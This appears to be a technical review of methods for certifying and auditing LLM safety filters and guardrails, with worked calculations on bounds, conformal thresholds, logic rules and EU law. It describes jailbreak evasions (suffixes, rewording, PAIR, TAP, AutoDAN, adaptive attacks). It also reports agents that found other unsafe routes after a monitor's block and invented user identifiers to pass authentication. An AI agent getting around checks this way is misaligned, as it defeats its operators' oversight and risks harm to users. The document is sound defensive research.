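coverage = Σ_c π_c × [1 − Φ((ln(τ / (1 − τ)) − μ_c) / σ_c)]

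π_c is the weight of cloud *c*, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. At each guard's best-balanced threshold, coverage was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. The researchers also tried the highest threshold that caught every harmful example in a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless items. For Llama, the two thresholds were the same:

| Guard | Threshold | Harmful items caught | Harmless items blocked | Coverage of the mixture |
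|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85% | 25% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 100% | 83% | 98% |
| BERT | 0.48 | 86% | 6% | 55% |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100% | 59% | 100% |
| Llama | 0.80 | 100% | 3% | 80% |

Coverage would be a poor way to choose between these guards. GPT-2 has the highest coverage at the balanced thresholds but is the least accurate of the three. BERT reaches 100% coverage only at a threshold that blocks more than half of the harmless items. The calculation is exact for the fitted clouds, but the clouds may not match the activations of real harmful prompts.

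#### Points that may not match any text

The worst point in a box combines the least suspicious value of every activation, and perhaps no prompt produces that combination. Kezins and colleagues cannot check whether one does, because the activations compress the whole prompt and there is no way to turn a point back into text. An auditor who finds a point that the filter fails to flag therefore has no example prompt to show the developer and no proof that an attacker could exploit the failure.

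Even if a box had no holes, a sender could rewrite a harmful prompt so that its activations fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover how the transformer places new prompts. The boxes also represent only the toxic content in the examples, so they give no assurance about requests for help with weapons or self-harm.

### Who describes the harm

Kezins and colleagues had to define harm through examples, and Wang and colleagues through predicates, because the mathematics cannot define it. The linear bound can show that no two changes will unblock a known scam message, but someone first has to identify the message as a scam, and a new kind of scam may not resemble it.

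Some safety requirements are easy to define, such as requiring a person to approve every payment or an agent to log in before it reads customer data. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes AgentProof, a tool that checks such rules on the graph of an agent's workflow before the workflow runs. It takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Of 18 workflows, 55% broke a rule about human approval. The tool needs the whole workflow in advance, so it cannot check plans that an agent makes while running.

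Other requirements are first written in ordinary language, and translating them into a formal language can change their meaning. On one benchmark covered by the survey, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning tasks into a formal language. Its output was grammatical in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in 24.8%. The best fine-tuned model got the meaning right in 34.2%. Newer models may do better, but a grammar check will not catch the remaining errors in meaning. Dantas and colleagues warn that verifying a plan against a wrong specification gives false assurance.

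A correct rule can still be too narrow. In one experiment the survey covers, a monitor blocked up to 94% of the unsafe actions of agents that carried out transactions, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly. After the monitor blocked one unsafe action, agents found other unsafe routes, and some invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks. Nobody has yet replicated this single study, but it shows why a proof about individual actions may not make a whole task safe.

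Omissions are easier to find in a readable specification. Someone who reads ProbGuard's kitchen rule can notice that it covers an unattended stove but not an unattended iron, and add a predicate for the iron. A box around a neural guard's activations is a long list of number ranges, so a reader cannot tell which harms it leaves out.

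## Guarantees available for any classifier, and certification

The proofs in the previous section depend on the model's structure. Other guarantees require only a filter's verdicts or scores, so an operator can get them for a neural guard with billions of parameters as well as for a short list of weights. This weakens the argument that certification requires a structured model, although each guarantee covers only certain changes to an input or a certain kind of traffic.

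### Erasing words and checking again

Senders can disguise a harmful prompt by adding text to it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a defence called erase-and-check, which runs an ordinary filter on the prompt and on shortened copies of it, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

Suppose a filter flags a ten-token request, but a sender gets the request through by adding five tokens at the end. Erase-and-check removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit of *d* tokens. After removing five, it has the original request again, and the filter flags it. It makes no difference which five tokens the sender chose. This gives the certificate:

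recall after any addition of up to *d* tokens ≥ the filter's recall on the original prompts

A tester can therefore measure the guaranteed recall without running any attacks. When Kumar and colleagues used the language model Llama 2 as the filter, the guaranteed recall was 92% on 520 harmful prompts. A fine-tuned DistilBERT caught all 120 of its test prompts. Without erase-and-check, an automated attack cut DistilBERT's recall to zero by adding 12 tokens.

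The cost depends on where the sender may add tokens. If additions can come only at the end, a limit of 20 tokens requires 20 shortened copies. If the sender can insert one block anywhere in a 100-token prompt, the same limit requires about 1,800. If the sender can scatter tokens throughout the prompt, the procedure has to remove every possible combination, and a limit of just six tokens requires about 1.3 billion copies. The table gives DistilBERT's results on harmless prompts, which must have been much shorter than that:

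| Where the sender may add tokens | Limit | Harmless prompts passed | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block anywhere | 30 | 98.3% | 0.30 s |
| Scattered | 2 | 100% | 0.32 s |
| Scattered | 4 | 100% | 4.59 s |
| Scattered | 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 s |

Each extra copy is another chance for a false alarm. Removing the last word of "How do I kill weeds" leaves "How do I kill", which a filter may well flag. Including shortened harmless prompts in DistilBERT's training data reduced this problem, but the model still blocked 2 of 120 harmless prompts in the single-block test. At that rate, if one prompt in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than 1% of blocked prompts would be harmful.

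The certificate covers only added text. It doesn't cover changes to the original prompt, such as rewording, which Kumar and colleagues leave to future work. It also applies only if the filter recognises the original prompt as harmful. High guaranteed recall isn't enough to recommend a filter, because one that blocked every prompt would score perfectly.

A monotone filter, which has only positive weights, gets a stronger guarantee from a single check, but it can't use evidence that a message is legitimate. Erase-and-check gives filters that do use such evidence limited protection against added text.

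Kumar and colleagues also tried a faster version that checks a random 30% of the shortened copies. It caught more than 90% of prompts with 20 added tokens, in less than 0.03 seconds each. The chance of checking the exact original prompt was only about 30%, so most catches must have come from copies that still contained part of the added text. This suggests that removing part of the added text stops the attack from working. However, the test used only one attack method, and the faster version has no certificate.

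### Voting over altered copies

Randomised smoothing runs a filter on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used it in 2019 to certify image classifiers. They added random noise to the images and proved that the vote could not change unless the original image changed by more than a calculable distance. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that this noise does not carry over to text, because tokens come from a fixed vocabulary. A word cannot be changed by a small numerical amount, as a pixel's brightness can.

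Methods for text alter the words instead, for example by hiding most of them in each copy. Suppose a message has *n* words, each copy shows *k* of them at random, and a sender replaces at most *r* words. A copy that shows none of the replaced words is exactly what it would have been without the replacements, so the filter gives the same verdict. The vote can therefore shift by no more than the share of copies that show a replaced word:

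largest possible shift = 1 − C(*n* − *r*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* words from *n*. If a message has 50 words and each copy shows ten, two replacements can shift the vote by at most 36 percentage points. A filter that flagged 90% of the copies would still flag at least 53%, so the message would stay blocked. Three replacements could shift the vote by almost 50 points, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

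The operator has to estimate the 90% from a sample, and 1,000 copies give an estimate accurate to about two percentage points. Chen's encoder takes 22 milliseconds per prompt, so running the copies one after another would take 22 seconds. The filter also has to recognise harm from a fifth of the words. Showing it more words would make this easier but weaken the guarantee.

Researchers have gradually extended certification to more kinds of text changes. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) lists earlier methods that deal with synonyms, random masking, insertions, deletions and reordering. *CluCERT* (2025) aims to certify larger changes efficiently by filtering the input first and calculating the guarantee for the filtered version. An auditor would therefore have to check the filtering step too.

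A related defence, SmoothLLM, changes characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the chatbot's responses. Its original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that attack success rates fall gradually as more characters change, and replaced this assumption with a probability that the attack fails. For example, if each altered copy defeats an attack with probability 0.8, a majority of five independent copies defeats it 94% of the time. The 0.8 has to come from tests of known attacks, so it may be too high for a new one.

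All the earlier certificates apply to single messages, while *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness* proposes bounds for whole conversations. The simplest way to combine guarantees is to add up the failure probabilities. If each of 20 messages has at most a 1% chance of failure, the conversation has at most a 20% chance. This does not help with a request spread over several messages that are harmful only in combination.

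### Setting a threshold from recorded attacks

Conformal calibration gives any filter a statistical guarantee. The operator scores recorded attacks with the filter and sets the threshold so that the filter would have stopped enough of them. *Conf-Guard* applies this method to conversations. Its score falls as a conversation becomes more suspicious, and the filter ends the conversation when the score is at or below a threshold λ, so a higher λ is stricter.

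Suppose the operator has *n* recorded attacks and wants to stop a share γ of future ones before the chatbot shows an unsafe answer. The rule is to choose the lowest λ that satisfies:

(1/*n*) × number of recorded attacks stopped in time ≥ ((*n* + 1) / *n*) × γ

With 99 recorded attacks and a target of 95%, the system has to stop 95 of them. The theorem then guarantees:

*p*(next attack stopped in time) ≥ γ

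This follows from ranking the 99 recorded attacks and the next one by how strict the threshold must be to stop each. If the next attack is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 easiest to stop.

The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that the recorded attacks and the next one were equally likely to come in any order. The assumption applies to whole conversations, so attackers may still change tactics from one message to the next. The researchers give the example of a developer who picks red teams at random from a pool and hires them to attack the chatbot. The developer must also choose the scoring method without using the recorded attacks.

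Guaranteeing a 95% target requires at least 19 recorded attacks, and guaranteeing 99.9% requires at least 999. With fewer, the only threshold that satisfies the rule ends every conversation at the start.

The guarantee is also an average over all the collections the operator might have recorded. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that the guarantee does not hold for each fixed collection. With 99 independent attacks in each collection and a target of 95%, about one collection in 40 would produce a threshold that stops fewer than 90% of attacks.

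The *Conf-Guard* researchers tested 78 combinations of guard, data and setting, and found no violations of the guarantee. But the theorem doesn't limit how many harmless conversations the system refuses. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded when each system refused 5% of harmless conversations. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to comply readily, so that its own refusals would not hide the guards' mistakes:

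| Source of the attacks | Best existing guard | Conf-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.2% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.8% | 3.4% |

Human attacks were much harder to stop, although their writers had produced them for earlier research and couldn't adapt them to this system. The version of Conf-Guard in the table let 75% of human attacks succeed when it refused 1% of harmless conversations, and 19% when it refused 15%. Stopping 95% of these attacks would mean refusing even more harmless conversations. The 47.2% figure has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the lead over the best existing guard is uncertain.

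Calibration only selects a threshold, so any improvement comes from the score. Conf-Guard combines an existing guard's probability with the message's distance from known harmless messages.

*C-SafeGen* (2026) applies conformal methods to a chatbot's answers as it writes them. An existing guard checks each claim, and the system can try a safer continuation if the chatbot makes no progress. The guarantee is an upper bound on the output's expected risk.

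### When attackers adapt

The conformal guarantee no longer holds when attackers learn from the filter's decisions. Suppose a filter stops 95% of recorded attacks, and someone discovers a method among the 5% it misses. If other attackers copy that method, the filter may stop almost none of the new attacks, even though the original calculation was correct.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. The 95% applies to one conversation, so an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

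*Conf-Guard* evaluated a mild form of adaptation by calibrating on ten attack strategies and testing on three others. The guarantee held in most cases but failed in some, including with Meta's Prompt Guard 2. All three strategies came from earlier research, and an attacker who designed one against the system could probably do more damage.

An operator can recalibrate with newer attacks, but must first find out which attacks the classifier missed. Some methods adjust the threshold as errors are discovered. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* describes one that limits the long-run average of errors. A low average may not be enough if a single successful attack can cause serious harm.

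Conformal calibration is more reliable when it limits false positives, because harmless traffic is easier to collect than attacks and honest users have no reason to adapt their messages to get blocked. *ConformalGuard* (2026) sets the threshold from confirmed legitimate examples, which limits the share of legitimate items that the filter blocks. Honest users' habits can still change, so the operator has to recalibrate periodically. Guaranteeing a false-positive rate of 0.01% with a useful threshold takes at least 9,999 harmless examples, and the guarantee does not cover recall.

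### What a test without failures proves

An auditor can also get a guarantee by testing a finished filter. If the filter misses a share *p* of attacks, the chance that it stops *n* independent attacks in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 3,000, this chance is about 5%. So if a filter stops all 3,000 attacks, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 0.1% of attacks. In general, the upper limit on the miss rate after *n* attacks without a miss is about 3/*n*. DistilBERT's perfect score on 120 harmful prompts is therefore compatible with missing up to about 2.5% of such prompts.

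The trials have to be independent draws from the kind of traffic the claim covers. If a tester makes 3,000 prompts from 30 templates, and the filter treats all the prompts from a template alike, there are only 30 independent trials, and the limit rises from 0.1% to about 10%. A clean result is also much weaker evidence if the developer got it by fixing every failure and repeating the same test.

Even a valid limit of 0.1% applies only to attacks drawn the same way as the test attacks. An attacker can easily use software to try thousands of prompts in search of ones the classifier misses.

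The same arithmetic works for false positives. To show that a filter blocks fewer than one harmless item in 10,000, an auditor needs to test it on about 30,000 harmless items and get no false alarms.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives hiring tools and the safety components of surgical robots as examples of high-risk systems. A filter that stops dangerous commands to a surgical robot would probably be high-risk, but an ordinary spam filter probably wouldn't.

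Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their lifecycle, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against tampered training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article does not specify a minimum recall or a type of model. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identified legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

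The documentation rules come closest to requiring a readable model. Annex IV, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon, requires providers to describe the system's "general logic", its main design choices and "the relevance of the different parameters". A provider could do this for a small linear filter by listing the weights. The wording does not exclude neural guards, but it does not specify how much detail a description of one would need. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page also lists a requirement to give the version number and explain how the version relates to earlier ones, which would help an auditor track a guard through retraining.

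The Act, as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires a high-risk system without trained models to meet the data-quality rules only for its test data. This lighter treatment would apply to a list of hand-written rules but not to naive Bayes, which learns from data just as a neural guard does.

One amendment directly concerns filters on AI systems that generate images and video. Since 2 December 2026, providers may not offer a system that foreseeably produces non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation's introductory text mentions prompt guardrails and content filters as possible safeguards. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try to bypass them in foreseeable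 ways. A provider can meet this test with any type of model that works well enough.

The EU's Digital Services Act, as adopted in 2022, requires online platforms to tell users when automated systems played a part in a moderation decision, and to publish indicators of those systems' accuracy and possible error rate. Staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the largest platforms must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. These duties don't prescribe a type of model either.

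Technical standards could make the AI Act's general wording more precise. A provider that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the rules they cover. But European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management at AI providers. Certifiers therefore still have no harmonised test of a filter's robustness.

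### What a certifier would need

A certifier could already issue a narrow certificate for a neural guard. For example, the certifier might state that version 3.2, at a threshold of 0.8, stops at least 95% of attacks like those an independent team produced in September, and blocks at most 0.1% of harmless messages like those from one week in October. The certificate would give the method and confidence level for each figure.

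To support these figures, the certifier would need a written definition of harm, a random sample of harmless traffic, and attacks the developer had not used. It would also need to test the complete system, because a test of the classifier alone would have missed the software fault in Anthropic's red-team exercise.

The certificate should expire when the developer retrains the guard or changes the threshold. Sangfor retrained its guard so often that a certifier would have had to repeat the tests every two weeks on average. Between tests, people with access to the deployed version should keep looking for new attacks, and the certifier should be able to suspend the certificate if they find one that works reliably.

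A readable model would need less testing to recertify. If retraining changes only 12 weights in a linear filter whose features record which words are present, the certifier can add up those changes to find the most any message's score could have moved. The certifier then needs to test only the messages whose old scores were close enough to the threshold to cross it. For a neural guard, the certifier would normally have to run the whole test again.

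## Neural detectors under explicit rules

An operator who wants both a neural network's accuracy and a readable policy can combine neural detectors with a small probabilistic model. The detectors estimate named facts about a message, such as whether it concerns self-harm, and the probabilistic model uses these estimates to decide whether to block it. LLMSymGuard also put a written rule on top of a network, but the rule used features that the network had learned. If people choose the facts, the rule can read like a sentence from a policy.

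### Weighted rules in R²-Guard

*R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) introduced a chatbot guardrail that takes scores from three existing neural detectors, one score for each category of harm and one for "unsafe" overall. It combines them in a Markov logic network, a model in which each logical rule has a weight and a combination of labels that breaks a rule becomes less probable but not impossible. One rule might be "self-harm implies unsafe", and another "instructions for self-harm imply self-harm".

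The model considers every possible world, meaning every way of making the statements true or false. It gives a world μ this score:

*F*(μ) = Πᵢ *p*(μᵢ) × exp(Σₖ *w*ₖ × [μ obeys rule *k*])

Here *p*(μᵢ) is the probability that the detectors give to the value of statement *i* in that world. The square bracket equals 1 if the world satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*ₖ is the rule's weight. The probability of "unsafe" is the total score of the worlds where the message is unsafe, divided by the total score of all worlds.

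Suppose the detectors give a message a 0.7 probability of self-harm and a 0.48 probability of being unsafe. The only rule is "self-harm implies unsafe", with a weight of 2, so a world that obeys it gets a factor of *e*², or 7.39:

| Self-harm | Unsafe | From the detectors | From the rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.7 × 0.48 = 0.336 | 7.39 | 2.483 |
| True | False | 0.7 × 0.52 = 0.364 | 1 | 0.364 |
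| False | True | 0.3 × 0.48 = 0.144 | 7.39 | 1.064 |
| False | False | 0.3 × 0.52 = 0.156 | 7.39 | 1.153 |

The two unsafe worlds account for 3.547 of the total 5.064, so the probability of "unsafe" rises from 0.48 to 0.70. At a threshold of 0.5, the rule changes the decision from pass to block.

With a single rule, the whole calculation reduces to multiplying the odds of "unsafe" by one factor, where *s* is the self-harm score:

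factor = 1 / (1 − *s* × (1 − *e*^(−*w*)))

Here the factor is 2.53. For any positive weight *w*, the factor is at least 1, grows with *s* and never exceeds *e*^*w*. An auditor can therefore prove that this rule never makes a message look safer, whatever the detectors output.

If several rules each link a category directly to "unsafe", their factors multiply. A detector for self-harm instructions that also gave 0.7, with its own rule of weight 2, would raise the result to 0.86. Both detectors may respond to the same sentence, so R²-Guard can count evidence twice, as naive Bayes does.

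### What the rules add to the detectors

Kang and Li compared R²-Guard with an ensemble that uses the same three detectors but takes the highest category score. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision over all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect filter. R²-Guard averaged 0.869 over six test sets and the ensemble 0.816. The gain was largest on a set of paired prompts that Kang and Li wrote themselves, where the score rose from 0.653 to 0.758. But Llama Guard alone scored 0.737 on that set, so much of the gain only made up for the ensemble scoring below Llama Guard.

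They also measured recall on harmful requests disguised by automated attacks, with a threshold of 0.5:

| Attack | Ensemble | R²-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 100% |
| Suffix optimised against an imitation of R²-Guard | 65.6% | 97.3% |
| AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts | 80.2% | 94.8% |
| PAIR, which has a language model reword the request | 55.7% | 58.1% |
| TAP, which searches over many rewordings | 27.8% | 37.5% |

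The rules helped a lot against added suffixes but hardly at all against PAIR. Kang and Li suggest that rewording can make a request less harmful, for example by changing a gun to a water gun. That may explain some of the misses. Rewording can also lower every score the rules depend on, leaving them little to amplify.

This test contained only harmful prompts, so it gives no false-positive rate. Rules that raise scores will catch more harmful prompts at a fixed threshold even if they add no information. A fairer test would lower the ensemble's threshold until both systems blocked the same share of harmless prompts. The AUPRC results don't depend on a threshold, which makes them better evidence that the rules help.

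The rule weights can come from real or simulated examples. To simulate examples, Kang and Li drew random category scores, discarded contradictory combinations and labelled an item unsafe if any category scored above 0.5. On the two collections they tried, the resulting weights did about as well as weights from real data. Simulation makes the rules easy to train, but all the knowledge about real messages is then in the detectors.

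### Keeping the calculation small

With *n* statements there are 2ⁿ worlds, so 20 categories plus "unsafe" give about 2.1 million. Kang and Li reduce this number with a probabilistic circuit, which splits the calculation into smaller sums and products. They group related categories, process each group in turn together with "unsafe", and pass the updated probability to the next group. Four groups of five categories need only 4 × 2⁶ = 256 worlds.

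The answer is exact if no rule connects categories in different groups, because the groups' effects on the odds then multiply. In the tests, the circuit cut the reasoning time from 0.112 to 0.006 seconds per message without changing the average AUPRC. Total time fell only from 1.45 to 1.35 seconds, since the neural detectors do most of the computation.

### How a wrong estimate changes the verdict

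Suppose the writer rewords the message that scored 0.7 for self-harm, and the detector now gives it 0.05. With the other score, the rule and its weight unchanged, the probability of "unsafe" is now 0.49. The message passes, and an auditor who checked the arithmetic would find no mistake.

The rule can also block a safe message. Suppose a nurse asks how to recognise self-harm injuries, and the detectors give 0.2 for "unsafe" but 0.9 for self-harm. The rule raises 0.2 to 0.53 and blocks the question. The self-harm score may be right, since the question does concern self-harm. In that case the rule is at fault, because discussing self-harm doesn't make a message unsafe. An auditor can see this by reading the rule.

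A capable attacker would probably lower both scores. If each fell to 0.05, the final probability would be 0.052. Explicit rules can combine several weak signs of harm, but they can't recover a sign that every detector missed.

### PL-Guard and its written policy

*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) presents a guardrail that makes more of the policy explicit. Its rules are written in ProbLog, a programming language for logic with uncertain facts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) had used ProbLog to adjust an agent's choice of action. Suppose an agent prefers accelerating to braking by 60 to 40, but a neural network detects a likely obstacle, so accelerating has only a 28% chance of being safe. If braking is always safe, the program changes the preference to about 30 to 70.

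In PL-Guard, the chatbot drafts an answer. A language model then reads the request and the draft and judges a list of predicates, such as "the request is harmful" and "the response refuses". PL-Guard scores each predicate from the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False", as ShieldGemma does with "Yes" and "No". Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are not calibrated.

ProbLog multiplies the probabilities of the facts that a rule requires. The rule for unsafe compliance, for example, requires a harmful request and a response with harmful instructions. If the probability of the strongest such rule exceeds 0.5, PL-Guard tells the chatbot to refuse or rewrite. Otherwise it checks whether the draft refuses a harmless request, and if so tells the chatbot to answer. PL-Guard uses the strongest rule because many weak ones could add up. Eight independent rules at 0.1 each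 would give a 57% chance that at least one applies.

The test used XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 harmful ones. The same chatbot, Phi-3, wrote every answer. In the judge system, Phi-3 also checked its own draft against the policy and revised it:

| System | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
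| No guardrail | 22.0% | 2.0% | 12.3 |
| Policy added to the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% | 14.8 |
| Judge model | 6.0% | 5.2% | 33.4 |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% | 30.4 |

PL-Guard gave 1 harmful answer, compared with 12 for the judge, but it refused 36 harmless prompts, compared with 13 for the judge. Chatterji and colleagues consider harmful answers the more serious error, though they say the judge has the best overall balance. Each system ran at a single setting, so a judge with stricter instructions might have matched PL-Guard. The size of the gap also depends on the grader. These figures come from grading by a Qwen model. A simple search for refusal phrases put the judge's rate of harmful answers at 38.5% instead of 6.0%.

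### Whether a more detailed policy helps

Chatterji and colleagues wrote four versions of the policy with help from GPT-5.5:

| Policy | Predicates | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 4 | 2.0% | 16.4% |
| Moderate | 8 | 1.5% | 16.0% |
| Detailed | 16 | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Very detailed | 24 | 0.5% | 14.4% |

More detail seems to help up to a point, but the minimal and detailed versions differ by only three harmful answers and five refusals. The policies were written for XSTest, so they may fit its prompts better than they fit ordinary traffic.

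The detailed policy has an omission that is visible in its text but not in its scores. It names self-harm in only one predicate, which covers harmless discussion of sensitive subjects. No predicate names requests for suicide methods, although those for violence or dangerous medical doses might catch some of these requests. The moderate policy does name self-harm as a danger, and the very detailed policy has a separate predicate for suicide methods, yet the detailed and very detailed policies have identical error rates. ProbGuard's kitchen rule had the same kind of omission.

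A reader can also see that the detailed policy includes a check for whether the response offers a safe alternative, but none of its rules uses the result. PL-Guard therefore computes a judgement that can't affect its verdict.

### Two decisions that can be checked by hand

When asked "How do I blow up a balloon?", the chatbot drafted a refusal. PL-Guard gave a probability of 0.867 that the draft was a refusal and 0.621 that the context was harmless. Their product is 0.54, just over the threshold, so PL-Guard instructed the chatbot to answer.

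PL-Guard handled a request for someone else's official record less well. The language model assigned a probability of 0.060 that the request was harmful and 0.107 that the draft contained harmful instructions. The product is 0.006, so PL-Guard kept the draft, which directed the user to a government office. XSTest counts the request as unsafe, but Chatterji and colleagues argue that this answer may be acceptable. They suggest adding predicates for whether the record belongs to someone else and whether the user has permission.

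Correcting only the estimate for the request, to 0.95, would still give a product of only 0.10. Both estimates have to be high, and even two estimates of 0.7 give 0.49, which is not enough. ProbLog multiplies the estimates because the program treats the facts as independent. But harmful instructions usually follow a harmful request, so the true probability of both could be as high as 0.7. This mistake is in the rules' assumptions, so an auditor can find it without examining the language model.

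### Rules for an agent's actions

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) applies Markov logic to agents that use websites. GPT-4o extracts rules from policy documents, splits vague ones and merges duplicates, and people may then correct the result. ShieldAgent groups the rules by action, so an attempt to delete data triggers only the rules about deletion. Language models and other tools check the facts those rules mention.

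ShieldAgent then compares the world in which the agent acts with the same world in which it doesn't. It allows the action if:

*p*(action) − *p*(no action) ≥ ε

Suppose a rule with a weight of 3 requires the user's consent before deletion, and the user hasn't consented. Deleting breaks the rule and scores 1, while not deleting obeys it and scores *e*³, or about 20.1. The probabilities are 0.047 and 0.953, a difference of about −0.91, so ShieldAgent blocks the deletion if ε is zero. If a tool wrongly reports consent, deleting and not deleting both obey the rule, so the difference is zero and ShieldAgent allows the deletion.

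ShieldAgent is more vulnerable to such errors than R²-Guard in one respect, because it records each fact only as true or false. If a tool finds that the user consented, that finding has the same effect whether the tool's confidence was barely sufficient or close to certainty.

For rules that only forbid actions, an auditor can also work out when the weights matter. With ε at zero, ShieldAgent blocks any action that breaks a rule with a positive weight, however small. With ε at −0.5, it allows an action if the weights of the rules it breaks add up to less than about 1.1.

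Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on about 3,000 recorded agent runs. Its accuracy was 90.4% or 91.7%, depending on the kind of attack, and its false-positive rate averaged 4.8%. A method that had GPT-4o check every rule separately reached about 82% accuracy, with false-positive rates of 15% to 18%, and took more than twice as long. ShieldAgent also has its own tools and two specially trained checking models, so this comparison doesn't show how much the weighted rules contribute.

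When ShieldAgent supervised an agent on the software site GitLab, the share of completed tasks that followed the policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, so about half still broke a rule. Some of the rules may also be wrong, because a language model translated the policy into rules, and the survey by Dantas and colleagues showed that such translations often change the meaning.

### HMMs distilled from language models

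A structured model can also steer a chatbot while it writes. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) introduced Ctrl-G, which distills a language model into an HMM by training the HMM on five million samples of the language model's text. An operator writes each constraint as a finite automaton, a set of states and permitted steps that accepts or rejects a text. The automaton might require a certain phrase or limit the number of words.

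Ctrl-G chooses each token in proportion to:

*p*(token | text so far) × *p*(constraint will hold | text so far and token)

Ctrl-G multiplies the language model's probability for each token by the HMM's estimate of the probability that the constraint will hold after that token. Suppose the language model gives one token 0.6 and another 0.4, but the HMM estimates that the constraint will hold in only 10% of continuations after the first and in 90% after the second. The products are 0.06 and 0.36, so Ctrl-G chooses the second token 86% of the time. The forward and backward calculations for HMMs produce these estimates without listing every continuation.

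In a text-editing test with required phrases and lengths, Ctrl-G met the constraints every time. GPT-4 met them 57% of the time when continuing a text and 36% when inserting a passage. Newer models would probably do better, but prompting alone still doesn't guarantee that the output will meet the constraints.

Zhang and colleagues call the HMM a "white-box approximation" of the language model. But it isn't inspectable, because it has 32,768 unnamed hidden states and about two billion parameters. Reading the transition table alone would take 34 years at one entry per second. An auditor could still calculate exactly how likely the HMM is to produce a given phrase within the next 20 tokens, but the answer would describe the HMM, not the language model it imitates.

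The guarantee doesn't depend on understanding the HMM. If a token makes the constraint impossible to meet, no continuation satisfies the automaton, so the second probability is zero. A poor HMM may make the text awkward, but it can't make forbidden text acceptable. The auditor needs to check the automaton and the software, which are both much smaller than the HMM.

In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B write function calls in a required format, using an automaton with and without a hidden Markov model (HMM). The automaton alone made every call follow the format and increased the time per token by 10%. Adding an HMM improved the choice among valid texts, but made generation 3 to 10 times slower than without constraints. When the system kept 16 candidate texts, 71.5% of calls were correct with a 1,024-state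 HMM and 71.6% with a 16,384-state HMM. Even the smaller HMM has far too many parameters for a person to read.

An automaton can forbid a list of words, but nobody can write one that recognises all toxic text. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) instead combines a 4,096-state HMM with a simple classifier. The classifier gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights to estimate the probability that a text is not toxic. The HMM averages this estimate over possible continuations. The system, TRACE, is unrelated to the guard benchmark of the same name.

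With GPT-2 Large, TRACE cut the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic text in 25 attempts from 25.4% to 2.6%, and generation took only about 10% longer. An auditor can look up the weight of any token, but these weights capture toxicity poorly. Their error in matching the scores of Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector, was 0.386, compared with 0.007 for a neural classifier. Perspective also measured the final results, so TRACE may partly have learned to lower Perspective's scores rather than toxicity itself. With another chatbot, separate ratings by GPT-4o-mini improved from 4.39 to 4.69 out of 5.

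### Where the audit stops

An auditor of a combined system can trace a verdict back to the estimated facts, but not into the neural networks that estimated them. A fact's name may not match what its detector responds to. For example, a "self-harm" detector might in practice respond to the word *cut*, and discovering this requires the same labelled examples and attacks as testing any other neural guard.

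Having many facts doesn't guarantee many independent checks either. In PL-Guard, one Phi-3 model drafts the answer and judges every predicate. A disguise that hides the harm in a request may also hide it in the response, and the rules would then receive two wrong estimates that appear to confirm each other. If the rules were published, an attacker would also know which estimates to lower.

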